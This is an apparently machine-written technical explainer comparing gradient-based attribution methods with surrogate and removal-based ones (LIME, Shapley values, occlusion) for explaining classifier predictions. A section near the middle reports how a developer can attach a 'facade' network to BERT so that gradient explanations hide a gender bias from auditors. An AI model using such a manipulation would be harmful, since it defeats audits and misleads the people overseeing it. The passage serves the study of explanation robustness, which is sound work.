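# Gradient-based and surrogate-model explainers: why gradient attributions often score higher on faithfulness

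## Explaining one prediction, and what it means for the explanation to be faithful

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as film reviews into positive or negative, or loan applications into approve or refuse. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why the classifier made a particular decision. An explainer is a second program that tries to show why. It takes one input and the classifier's prediction for it, and scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to that prediction.

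Dozens of explainers exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means that two explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) This disagreement matters, for example, to creditors in the United States, who must state the principal reasons when they turn down an applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the law requires those reasons to match the real basis of the model's decision. If two explainers give different reasons, the creditor needs a justification for choosing between them.

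Gradient-based explainers, which use the derivatives of the classifier's output, are often said to be more faithful to the classifier than explainers that alter the input and record how the output changes. This claim goes back to *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), which compared the two approaches on text classifiers. The tendency was observed with particular models, data and tests, and its scope remains to be established. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) states it more broadly, citing the 2020 results for the view that gradient explanations "have been shown to perform best across many metrics, models, and tasks". For images, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that methods that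 edit the input are "closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients" because they measure what the model does when evidence is kept or removed.

### The score, the attribution and the gradient

A classifier takes a list of features x = (x1, …, xd), such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. For each class, it computes a number that grows with the support for that class. An explainer uses the number for one class, called the classifier score, s(x). It normally picks the class that the classifier predicts for x, and keeps that class when it runs the classifier on other inputs.

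The score can be the probability of the class or its logit, the raw number from which the network computes the probability. Networks usually turn logits into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of one class's logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise just because another class's logit falls. Suppose a review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The probability of "positive" is then 0.88. If the "negative" logit drops to −1, that probability rises to 0.95, although the "positive" logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason when searching for the image that best fits a class, and it also used them to explain single predictions.

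An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature mattered to one prediction. The numbers may be signed or unsigned. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates signed scores with a model that predicts a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. Unsigned scores keep only the size of each effect, so "no fatigue" could rank first and be mistaken for evidence of flu. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, so their scores are unsigned. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves that method out of its comparison because absolute values hide negative evidence.

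The gradient is the slope of the score. For example, the score s(x) = x² has a single feature, and at x = 3 the score is 9. Raising x by 0.01 raises the score to 9.0601, an increase about six times as large as the change in x, because the gradient at x = 3 is 6. With several features, each has its own slope, which measures the effect of a small change in that feature while the others stay fixed, and "the gradient" means the whole list of slopes. For images, Simonyan and colleagues interpret the pixels with the largest slopes as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

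Gradient explanations build on linear models. In a linear score, s(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b, each weight is the slope of the score with respect to its feature, and that slope is the same for every input. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but a linear function approximates it well very close to any one input, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that input. Further away, the approximation can fail badly. In the one-feature example, the slope of 6 at x = 3 implies that reducing x to 0 should lower the score by 6 × 3 = 18 points, but it actually lowers the score by 9.

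### Three kinds of explainer

A gradient-based explainer needs access to the inside of the model because it gets the slopes from a backward pass, which works back from the score through the network, layer by layer, to the input. One pass gives the slopes for all features. The model must also have usable slopes, as a neural network does. A decision tree doesn't have them because its output jumps from one value to another and is flat in between.

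A surrogate explainer needs only the classifier's outputs. It runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, and KernelSHAP both work this way.

Removal-based explainers, like surrogate explainers, need only the classifier's outputs, but they don't fit a second model. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. Shapley value sampling adds or removes features in many random combinations and averages the change each feature makes. Someone who can run a classifier but can't access its internals has to use a removal-based or surrogate explainer, however well gradient-based ones do in tests.

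These groups overlap. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) class 26 methods as "removal-based explanations", including LIME and SHAP, since both switch features off before they fit anything. In a narrower sense, the term covers only methods that score the removals directly. Covert and colleagues also point out that some methods use gradients as infinitesimal perturbations of the input. All these explainers therefore measure responses to changes in the input, but they differ in how large the changes are and in what they do with the responses.

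### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two separate qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They think confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A convincing explanation that is wrong about the model could be worse than one that nobody believes, because the judge may rely on it, with legal consequences for the defendant.

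They also imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would come to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, so the explainer would be useful even though it is completely unfaithful.

In a reverse case from real data, an explanation looked absurd but was probably correct. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, yet LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are poor reasons for assigning a post to the atheism class. But "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belong to that class, so training would lead a classifier to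 rely on the word, a fault that an explainer designed to please readers would have hidden.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-marked "correct" explanations, since these record how people think the task should be done. A common test for images has the same problem. Researchers draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly where their explainer also picked out pixels on the leaf. The test would count those pixels as errors, even though the leaf may well have helped the classifier recognise the butterfly.

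It is harder to define what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "true reasoning process", but there is no agreed way to write that process down and compare an explanation with it. Shanklin and colleagues use a more modest definition of faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. We can at least check behaviour by running the model. But the definition still leaves much open, and they show that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

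Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any attribution compresses a complicated calculation into a short list of numbers, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs and see little use in collecting counterexamples. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. If they are right, the claim that gradients are more faithful than surrogates is incomplete without a model, a dataset and, following Shanklin and colleagues, a faithfulness test.

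### Sensitivity and contribution

Two explainers can also disagree without either being wrong, because "how much did this feature matter?" has more than one meaning. Ancona and colleagues show this with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second.

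| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Sensitivity (the weight) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution (weight × amount) | $105,000 | $10,000 |

Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. By that measure, the second investment matters about ten times as much as the first, so the next dollar should go there. Contribution is how much of the output is due to the feature's current value. The first investment contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000, so it ranks higher by this measure. Both rankings describe the model correctly, even though they are opposite.

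A contribution always depends on a comparison. The figures in the table compare the investor with someone who has invested nothing. This comparison point is called the baseline, and its values stand for the absence of each feature. If we instead compare the investor with someone who also has $100,000 in the first investment but nothing in the second, the contributions become $0 and $10,000. The ranking flips again, though neither the model nor the input has changed. Sundararajan and colleagues relate the need for a baseline to how people ordinarily assign blame, which involves imagining the situation without the supposed cause.

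For images the usual baseline is a black picture, and for text it may be a vector of zeros in place of each word. Zero sometimes makes little sense, so in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA. They advise asking what one wants to measure differences against. A plain gradient uses no baseline, which they consider a limitation because the gradient describes the score only at the input itself.

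The same distinction applies to words in text classifiers. Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a model can be highly sensitive at some position in a sentence, but whether the word there was important to the prediction depends on which word it is. They suggest using the gradient to measure sensitivity and methods that multiply gradients by the input to measure contribution. Terminology varies between papers. Bastings and Filippova call contribution "saliency", while Ancona and colleagues use "local" for attributions that measure sensitivity and "global" for those that measure contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues use "Sensitivity" for a rule that if the input differs from the baseline in just one feature and the prediction differs too, that feature must get a nonzero score.

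*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing attributions that measure sensitivity separately from those that measure contribution, because the two types capture different aspects of the model. A test designed for contributions would give even a perfect list of sensitivities a low score, because the list measures something different.

### Two small functions

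Real networks are too complex to work through by hand, but two small functions reproduce much of what makes them hard to explain. Both functions use a baseline of zero for every feature.

In the interaction example, the score is s(x) = 3·x1·x2 + x3 and the input is x = (1, 1, 1). The score is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The third feature adds its own value, while the first two count only in combination. Setting either x1 or x2 to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting both to zero also lowers it by 3, although the separate losses would suggest 6. An attribution has only one number for each feature, so it cannot correctly predict all three drops. Scores of 3 for both x1 and x2 correctly predict the drop from removing one of them but overstate the drop from removing both, while scores of 1.5 correctly predict the drop from removing both but understate the drop from removing one.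 Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for five explainers including occlusion, the scores add up correctly for every possible set of removed features only if the model behaves linearly.

The saturation example is s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) at x = (1, 1). The score is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The sum x1 + x2 is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a small change to either feature leaves the score unchanged, and the gradient is zero for both. Removing one feature also leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough to reach the ceiling. The score falls only when both are removed. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with this behaviour to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal can fail in the same way. Both methods give each feature an attribution of zero, although the prediction depends only on these two features.

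## Explainers that read the classifier's gradients

All gradient-based explainers start by computing gradients of the classifier's score. They differ mainly in where they compute the gradients and how they use them.

### Every slope from one backward pass

A neural network computes its score in many small steps, and each step has a slope that is easy to calculate. By the chain rule, the slopes of successive steps multiply. In the interaction example, s(x) = 3·x1·x2 + x3, the forward pass could first compute the product p = x1·x2 and then the score, 3p + x3. The backward pass starts from the score, which rises by 3 for each unit of p and by 1 for each unit of x3. At the input (1, 1, 1), p rises by 1 for each unit of x1 or x2. Multiplying gives a slope of 3 × 1 = 3 for both x1 and x2, and the slope for x3 is 1.

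The computer had to calculate the slope at p only once, although the slopes for x1 and x2 both depend on it. In a deep network, the slopes for different features share nearly all their calculations in this way, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every feature. This pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because a layer that connects 1,000 numbers to 500 others takes 500,000 multiplications in either direction. Computing a gradient therefore takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, since the forward pass has to come first, and some extra memory to store that pass's intermediate results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and measuring their slopes by changing each one slightly in turn would take 150,529 forward passes.

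### The plain gradient

The simplest of these explainers, often called saliency, reports the slopes as they are. It takes a network, an input x and a class, and gives feature i the attribution

aᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ,

where the right-hand side is the slope of the score with respect to xᵢ at the input. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute slope among a pixel's three colour values, so that each pixel had one unsigned score. They also used the resulting maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had never trained their network on boxes. Large slopes therefore tend to fall on the object, which makes the maps plausible without showing that they are faithful.

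The plain gradient is (3, 3, 1) in the interaction example and (0, 0) in the saturation example, where s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) is evaluated at (1, 1). Both gradients are exact as sensitivities, but the zeros are a poor explanation of why the score is 1 and not 0.

### Gradient times input

To estimate contributions, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂s/∂xᵢ.

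This is a straight-line estimate of how much the score would fall if the feature went to zero. It is exact in a linear model, where it gives the $105,000 and $10,000 from the investment example. It can be far off on a curve such as s(x) = x², as in the earlier example where the estimate was 18 and the true fall was 9.

The interaction example shows a similar error. Every feature equals 1, so gradient times input is again (3, 3, 1). These attributions sum to 7, although the score is 4 and the baseline score is 0, because the method counts the term 3·x1·x2 twice, once for each feature in it. In the saturation example, the slope is zero, so multiplying by the input leaves the attribution at (0, 0).

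Multiplying by the input also makes the result depend on how the data encode a feature. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the ball can never show up in the map, whatever the gradient. They also warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

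### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, gets round saturation by taking slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. It averages each feature's slope along the straight line between them and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average slope. The user has to supply the baseline as well as the network, the input and the class.

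In the interaction example with a baseline of zero, the line passes through the points (α, α, α). The slope for x1 is 3·x2, which equals 3α and grows steadily from 0 to 3, so its average is 1.5. The slope for x2 also averages 1.5, and the slope for x3 is always 1. The attribution is therefore (1.5, 1.5, 1), which sums to 4.

In the saturation example, x1 + x2 equals 2α along the line and reaches the ceiling of 1 halfway. Both slopes are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of the plain gradient's (0, 0).

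The sums come out right because the attributions always add up to s(x) − s(x′), the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property is called completeness. On each tiny stretch of the line, the change in the score is the sum of each feature's slope times its movement, and adding up all the stretches gives the whole change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. An attribution of 0.5 is half a point of that difference. But completeness doesn't determine how to divide the difference among the features, and it doesn't guarantee that removing one feature would lower the score by its attribution. In the interaction example, removing x1 still lowers the score by 3 points, although its attribution is 1.5.

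A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line, computing a gradient at each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Completeness provides a way to check the approximation, since the attributions in the interaction example should sum to 4. With 20 equal steps, measured at the end of each step, they are (1.575, 1.575, 1), which sum to 4.15, or 3.75% too high. More steps would bring the sum closer to 4.

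The choice of baseline can matter much more than the number of steps. If the baseline in the interaction example is (0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), the second feature no longer changes, so its attribution is 0 and the first gets all 3 points of the interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose score is near zero, but both baselines here score exactly zero. They add that a baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, which requires judging what absence means for the data at hand.

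The straight line is also a choice. If we raise x1 from 0 to 1 first and then x2, the score changes only while x2 rises, so x2 gets all 3 points. Raising x2 first gives all 3 to x1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with several axioms. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that have the same output for every input. The other axioms include completeness, zero attribution for a feature that never affects the score, and a rule for combining networks by weighted sums. Only methods that add up slopes along paths always satisfy these axioms, and among single paths, only the straight line also treats interchangeable features alike.

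Attributions can also be averaged over several paths, which can change the scores. For s(x) = min(x1, x2) at x = (1, 3), x1 is the smaller feature all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. A Shapley calculation, which averages over the orders in which features can be added, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so anyone who reports an attribution should also report its baseline and path.

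### SmoothGrad

A gradient can also mislead when it changes too quickly from point to point. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph. The network classified the picture correctly throughout, yet the gradients for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply. They suspect that such fluctuations make many gradient maps look speckled, although they acknowledge that the speckles might faithfully reflect what the network does.

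Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

aᵢ = (1/n) × [∂s(x + ε₁)/∂xᵢ + … + ∂s(x + εₙ)/∂xᵢ].

Each ε is a new list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The output is each feature's sensitivity, averaged over a small neighbourhood of the input. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because there was no known correct answer, so their experiments support plausibility more than faithfulness. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that SmoothGrad agrees on average with a form of LIME, so gradient-based and surrogate explainers partly overlap.

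SmoothGrad's noise pushes some pixel values outside their valid range, where the network has had no training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures this by the probability of drawing such a value, and reports a proportion as high as 12.6% for almost every SmoothGrad map.

SmoothGrad barely changes the slopes for the two small functions. In the interaction example, the noise raises and lowers the slopes equally often, and they still average (3, 3, 1). In the saturation example, with σ = 0.2, the noise brings x1 + x2 below the ceiling in only about one copy in 5,000, so the average slope is practically zero.

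| Explainer | Interaction example | Saturation example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 3, 1), sum 7 | (0, 0), sum 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | (1.5, 1.5, 1), sum 4 | (0.5, 0.5), sum 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | (3, 3, 1) | about (0, 0) |
| Change in score from baseline to input | 4 | 1 |

### Methods that alter or reuse the backward pass

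Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass lets a gradient through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. Its maps look cleaner, but they are not gradients of the network, because the method discards the paths through which a feature could lower the score.

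Grad-CAM keeps the true gradient but stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a set of coarse maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values, which highlight regions of the image rather than single pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the classifier's score and passes it backward through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. *Robust Explainability* (2021) calls the principle conservation, because the method aims to preserve the total from layer to layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks without additive constants.

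When a network contains constants, LRP's explanation can depend on how the network is written. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small ReLU networks that give the same output for every input, though one subtracts a constant of 1 before a ReLU and the other subtracts it after. LRP explains the same prediction differently for the two networks, as does DeepLIFT, a related method by Shrikumar and colleagues. Integrated Gradients gives the same explanation for both because it uses only true gradients, which depend only on the function the network computes.

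### From embeddings to words

None of these formulas applies directly to a word. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't change by a small amount, so the classifier's score has no slope with respect to it. But a text classifier first converts each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers learned in training, and the score does have a slope with respect to each of those numbers. A gradient-based explainer therefore has to combine the hundreds of slopes for each word into one attribution score, a step called token aggregation.

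Suppose that embeddings have only four numbers, and that the backward pass gives these slopes for two words of a review:

| Word | Slopes | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (4, −4, 2, −2) | 0 | √40 ≈ 6.3 |
| the | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | √4 = 2 |

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The mean gives "dull" a score of zero and ranks "the" first, while the norm scores "dull" about three times as high as "the". The mean describes how the classifier's score changes when all four numbers in the embedding rise together, but that direction normally has no special meaning, and large slopes of opposite sign cancel. The norm is the slope in the direction that changes the classifier's score fastest. Slopes can't cancel in the norm, but the scores it gives are always unsigned. Atanasova and colleagues tried both, and the choice affected the faithfulness scores of their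 gradient methods.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. If the embedding of "dull" is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the result is 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 4, a signed estimate of what the word contributes compared with a vector of zeros. No word has an all-zero embedding, but Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

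### Sanity checks with randomised networks

A convincing map may depend little on the network it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the explanations before and after. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. An explainer that depends on what the network has learned should give clearly different maps in both tests.

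The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even after all the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a classifier. If a method draws nearly the same outlines for a trained and a random network, it cannot help find faults in the trained one.

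With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the bird in one test picture stayed visible in the maps after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost at once when they were kept. Multiplying by the input explains much of this, because it puts the outline of the picture on the map whatever the gradients are.

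Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to how an earlier workshop version of the work treated Integrated Gradients. That version used images of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, those pixels get an attribution of exactly zero from any network, and the shared zeros push the correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the signed correlation fell to 0. The unsigned correlation fell to about 0.4, which is roughly what two sets of random slopes produce when multiplied by the same image. The objection is convincing, but it doesn't help a user who looks at an unsigned map and sees a digit.

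Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also question the failure of guided backpropagation. When a picture contains a single object, a random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to that object, so their maps will look alike even if the explainer works correctly. They therefore built pictures of two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network. For the trained network, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso, so both methods pass on this task.

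A method can also pass the randomization test for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score on one of the test's similarity measures, because two unrelated sets of noise don't resemble each other. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass. Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of the image with blurred patches and recorded the effect on the network's output. On this measure, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP, which do worst on the randomization test, did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

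The results are different for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then randomised it. The Integrated Gradients attributions changed completely, with or without multiplication by the input. An embedding has no visible outline for the multiplication to copy into the attributions, and adding up the scores within each word cancels much of what the multiplication contributes. They checked their averages on only ten inputs, but this account fits the way token aggregation works, and it suggests that the conclusions about image maps don't apply to text classifiers.

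A small change to a method can also affect whether it passes the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the classes instead of one and lets the classes compete for each pixel. With this change, gradient times input and LRP both pass.

### Gradients that a developer can manipulate

Sanity checks assume that nobody has tampered with the network. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* how a developer could hide what a model relies on from an outside auditor. They trained a small second network, the facade, to give every class the same probability while having very large gradients at a chosen place, such as the first word of the text. They then merged it with a BERT classifier by adding the two networks' outputs. Because the facade favours no class, the merged model's predictions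 still come from BERT, but the facade's gradients are so much larger than BERT's that they hide them.

On sentiment classification, the merged model agreed with the original on 99% of predictions. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the first word got the highest attribution. The last column gives the results after Wang and colleagues also retrained the original BERT to have small gradients.

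| Explainer | Original BERT | With facade | With facade and retrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

The slopes in the middle column are mathematically correct for the merged model, but they mislead because real sentences occupy only isolated points in embedding space. A model can be very steep around those points and still give almost the same predictions as the original at each one. Integrated Gradients is harder to manipulate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, since the merged model and the original compute nearly the same function and should therefore have similar attributions. The last column shows how far a determined developer can weaken that protection.

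In another experiment, Wang and colleagues built a classifier that distinguished surgeons from physicians using their biographies and relied heavily on gender. The facade hid this bias by moving the attributions elsewhere. An auditor who trusted the gradients could have approved the model.

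## Explainers that fit a surrogate or remove parts of the input

Surrogate and removal-based explainers need only the classifier's scores for altered inputs. They differ in how they alter the input and in how they turn the scores into an attribution.

### LIME

LIME first divides the input into units that a person can understand, which need not be the features that the classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues used the words of a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image, called superpixels. A mask lists which units stay (1) and which go (0). Removing a word deletes it, and removing a superpixel turns it grey. The algorithm then has five steps:

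1. Pick a random number of units to keep, choose that many at random and switch off the rest. Repeat until there are N masks.
2. Build the altered input for each mask and run the classifier on it.
3. Weight each altered input by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width, which the user can set. Inputs close to the original count most.
4. Select K units with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.
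5. Fit a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares, using only those K units, and report its coefficients as the attribution.

If the surrogate gives the word "dull" a coefficient of −0.2 for the class "positive", the word lowers the surrogate's probability for that class by 0.2, whichever other words are present. The classifier may treat "dull" quite differently after "never".

These explainers have to run the model many times. With 5,000 masks, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network. Computing a gradient takes roughly as much computation as two runs of the model.

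Numeric columns, such as age or income, have no obvious value that means "absent", so LIME draws new values for them using statistics of the training data. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the standard software also sorts each numeric column into four bins by default. Without the bins, a coefficient is a slope and measures sensitivity, whereas with on/off units it measures the effect of a unit's presence, which is closer to a contribution. Two people who both used LIME may therefore have measured different things.

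### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion removes one unit at a time and records how far the score falls:

aᵢ = s(x) − s(x without unit i).

For d units this takes d + 1 runs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to images by sliding a grey square across a photograph and watching the classifier's output. This was meant to show whether the classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings.

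A single removal can miss a feature that has a backup, and it credits the same joint effect to every feature involved. Shapley values avoid both problems by considering features in combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each feature with the change in score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

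φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three rules. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, which is completeness under another name. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution must not fall. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't settle what "absent" should mean.

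Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute as the number of features grows, because ten features have 1,024 possible sets and thirty have more than a billion. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) therefore estimates them with Shapley value sampling, which adds the features in several random orders and averages how much the model's output changes when each feature is added.

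### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates the same values by regression. Like LIME, it draws masks, runs the classifier and fits a linear model by weighted least squares, but it weights a mask with k of its d features switched on by

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k features on. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, one seventieth as much. LIME's weights only fall as more units disappear. These rise again towards the empty mask, because a Shapley value counts what a feature adds when it arrives first as well as when it arrives last.

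The formula divides by zero for the full and empty masks, which amounts to giving them infinite weight. The linear model must therefore match the classifier exactly on those two masks, which Sarpong and Commey write as two hard constraints on the fit. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every mask, and an estimate if it uses only a sample of them.

KernelSHAP replaces an absent feature with values from a set of background examples and averages the scores. Patel used 1,500 masks and 40 background rows, so one explanation took 60,000 model evaluations. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling and LIME on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than Shapley value sampling for similar accuracy, while LIME's results could differ considerably from the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods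 for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already shown that the choice of kernel strongly affects how a linear surrogate divides up non-linear effects.

### The two small functions again

In the interaction example, s(x) = 3·x1·x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1), occlusion removes each feature alone and measures the drop in s, which gives (3, 3, 1). Shapley values instead average the change in s from adding a feature over all possible orders. Adding x1 raises s by 3 if x2 has already been added and by 0 if it hasn't. x1 comes after x2 in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1.5, and by symmetry so is that of x2.

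If each of the eight masks appears once, all have equal weight and K allows every feature, each LIME coefficient is the average score with the feature on minus the average score with it off. With x1 on, the four scores are 0, 1, 3 and 4, which average 2. With x1 off, they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the coefficient for x1 is 1.5.

In the saturation example, s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), occlusion gives (0, 0) because either feature alone keeps the score at 1. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over both orders of adding the features. In each order, the first feature raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the values are (0.5, 0.5).

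| Explainer | Interaction example | Saturation example | Gradient-based explainer with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (3, 3, 1) | (0, 0) | Plain gradient |
| Shapley values | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Integrated Gradients |
| LIME, all masks, no weights | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Integrated Gradients |
| LIME, all masks, σ = 1 | (2.19, 2.19, 1) | (0.27, 0.27) | None |

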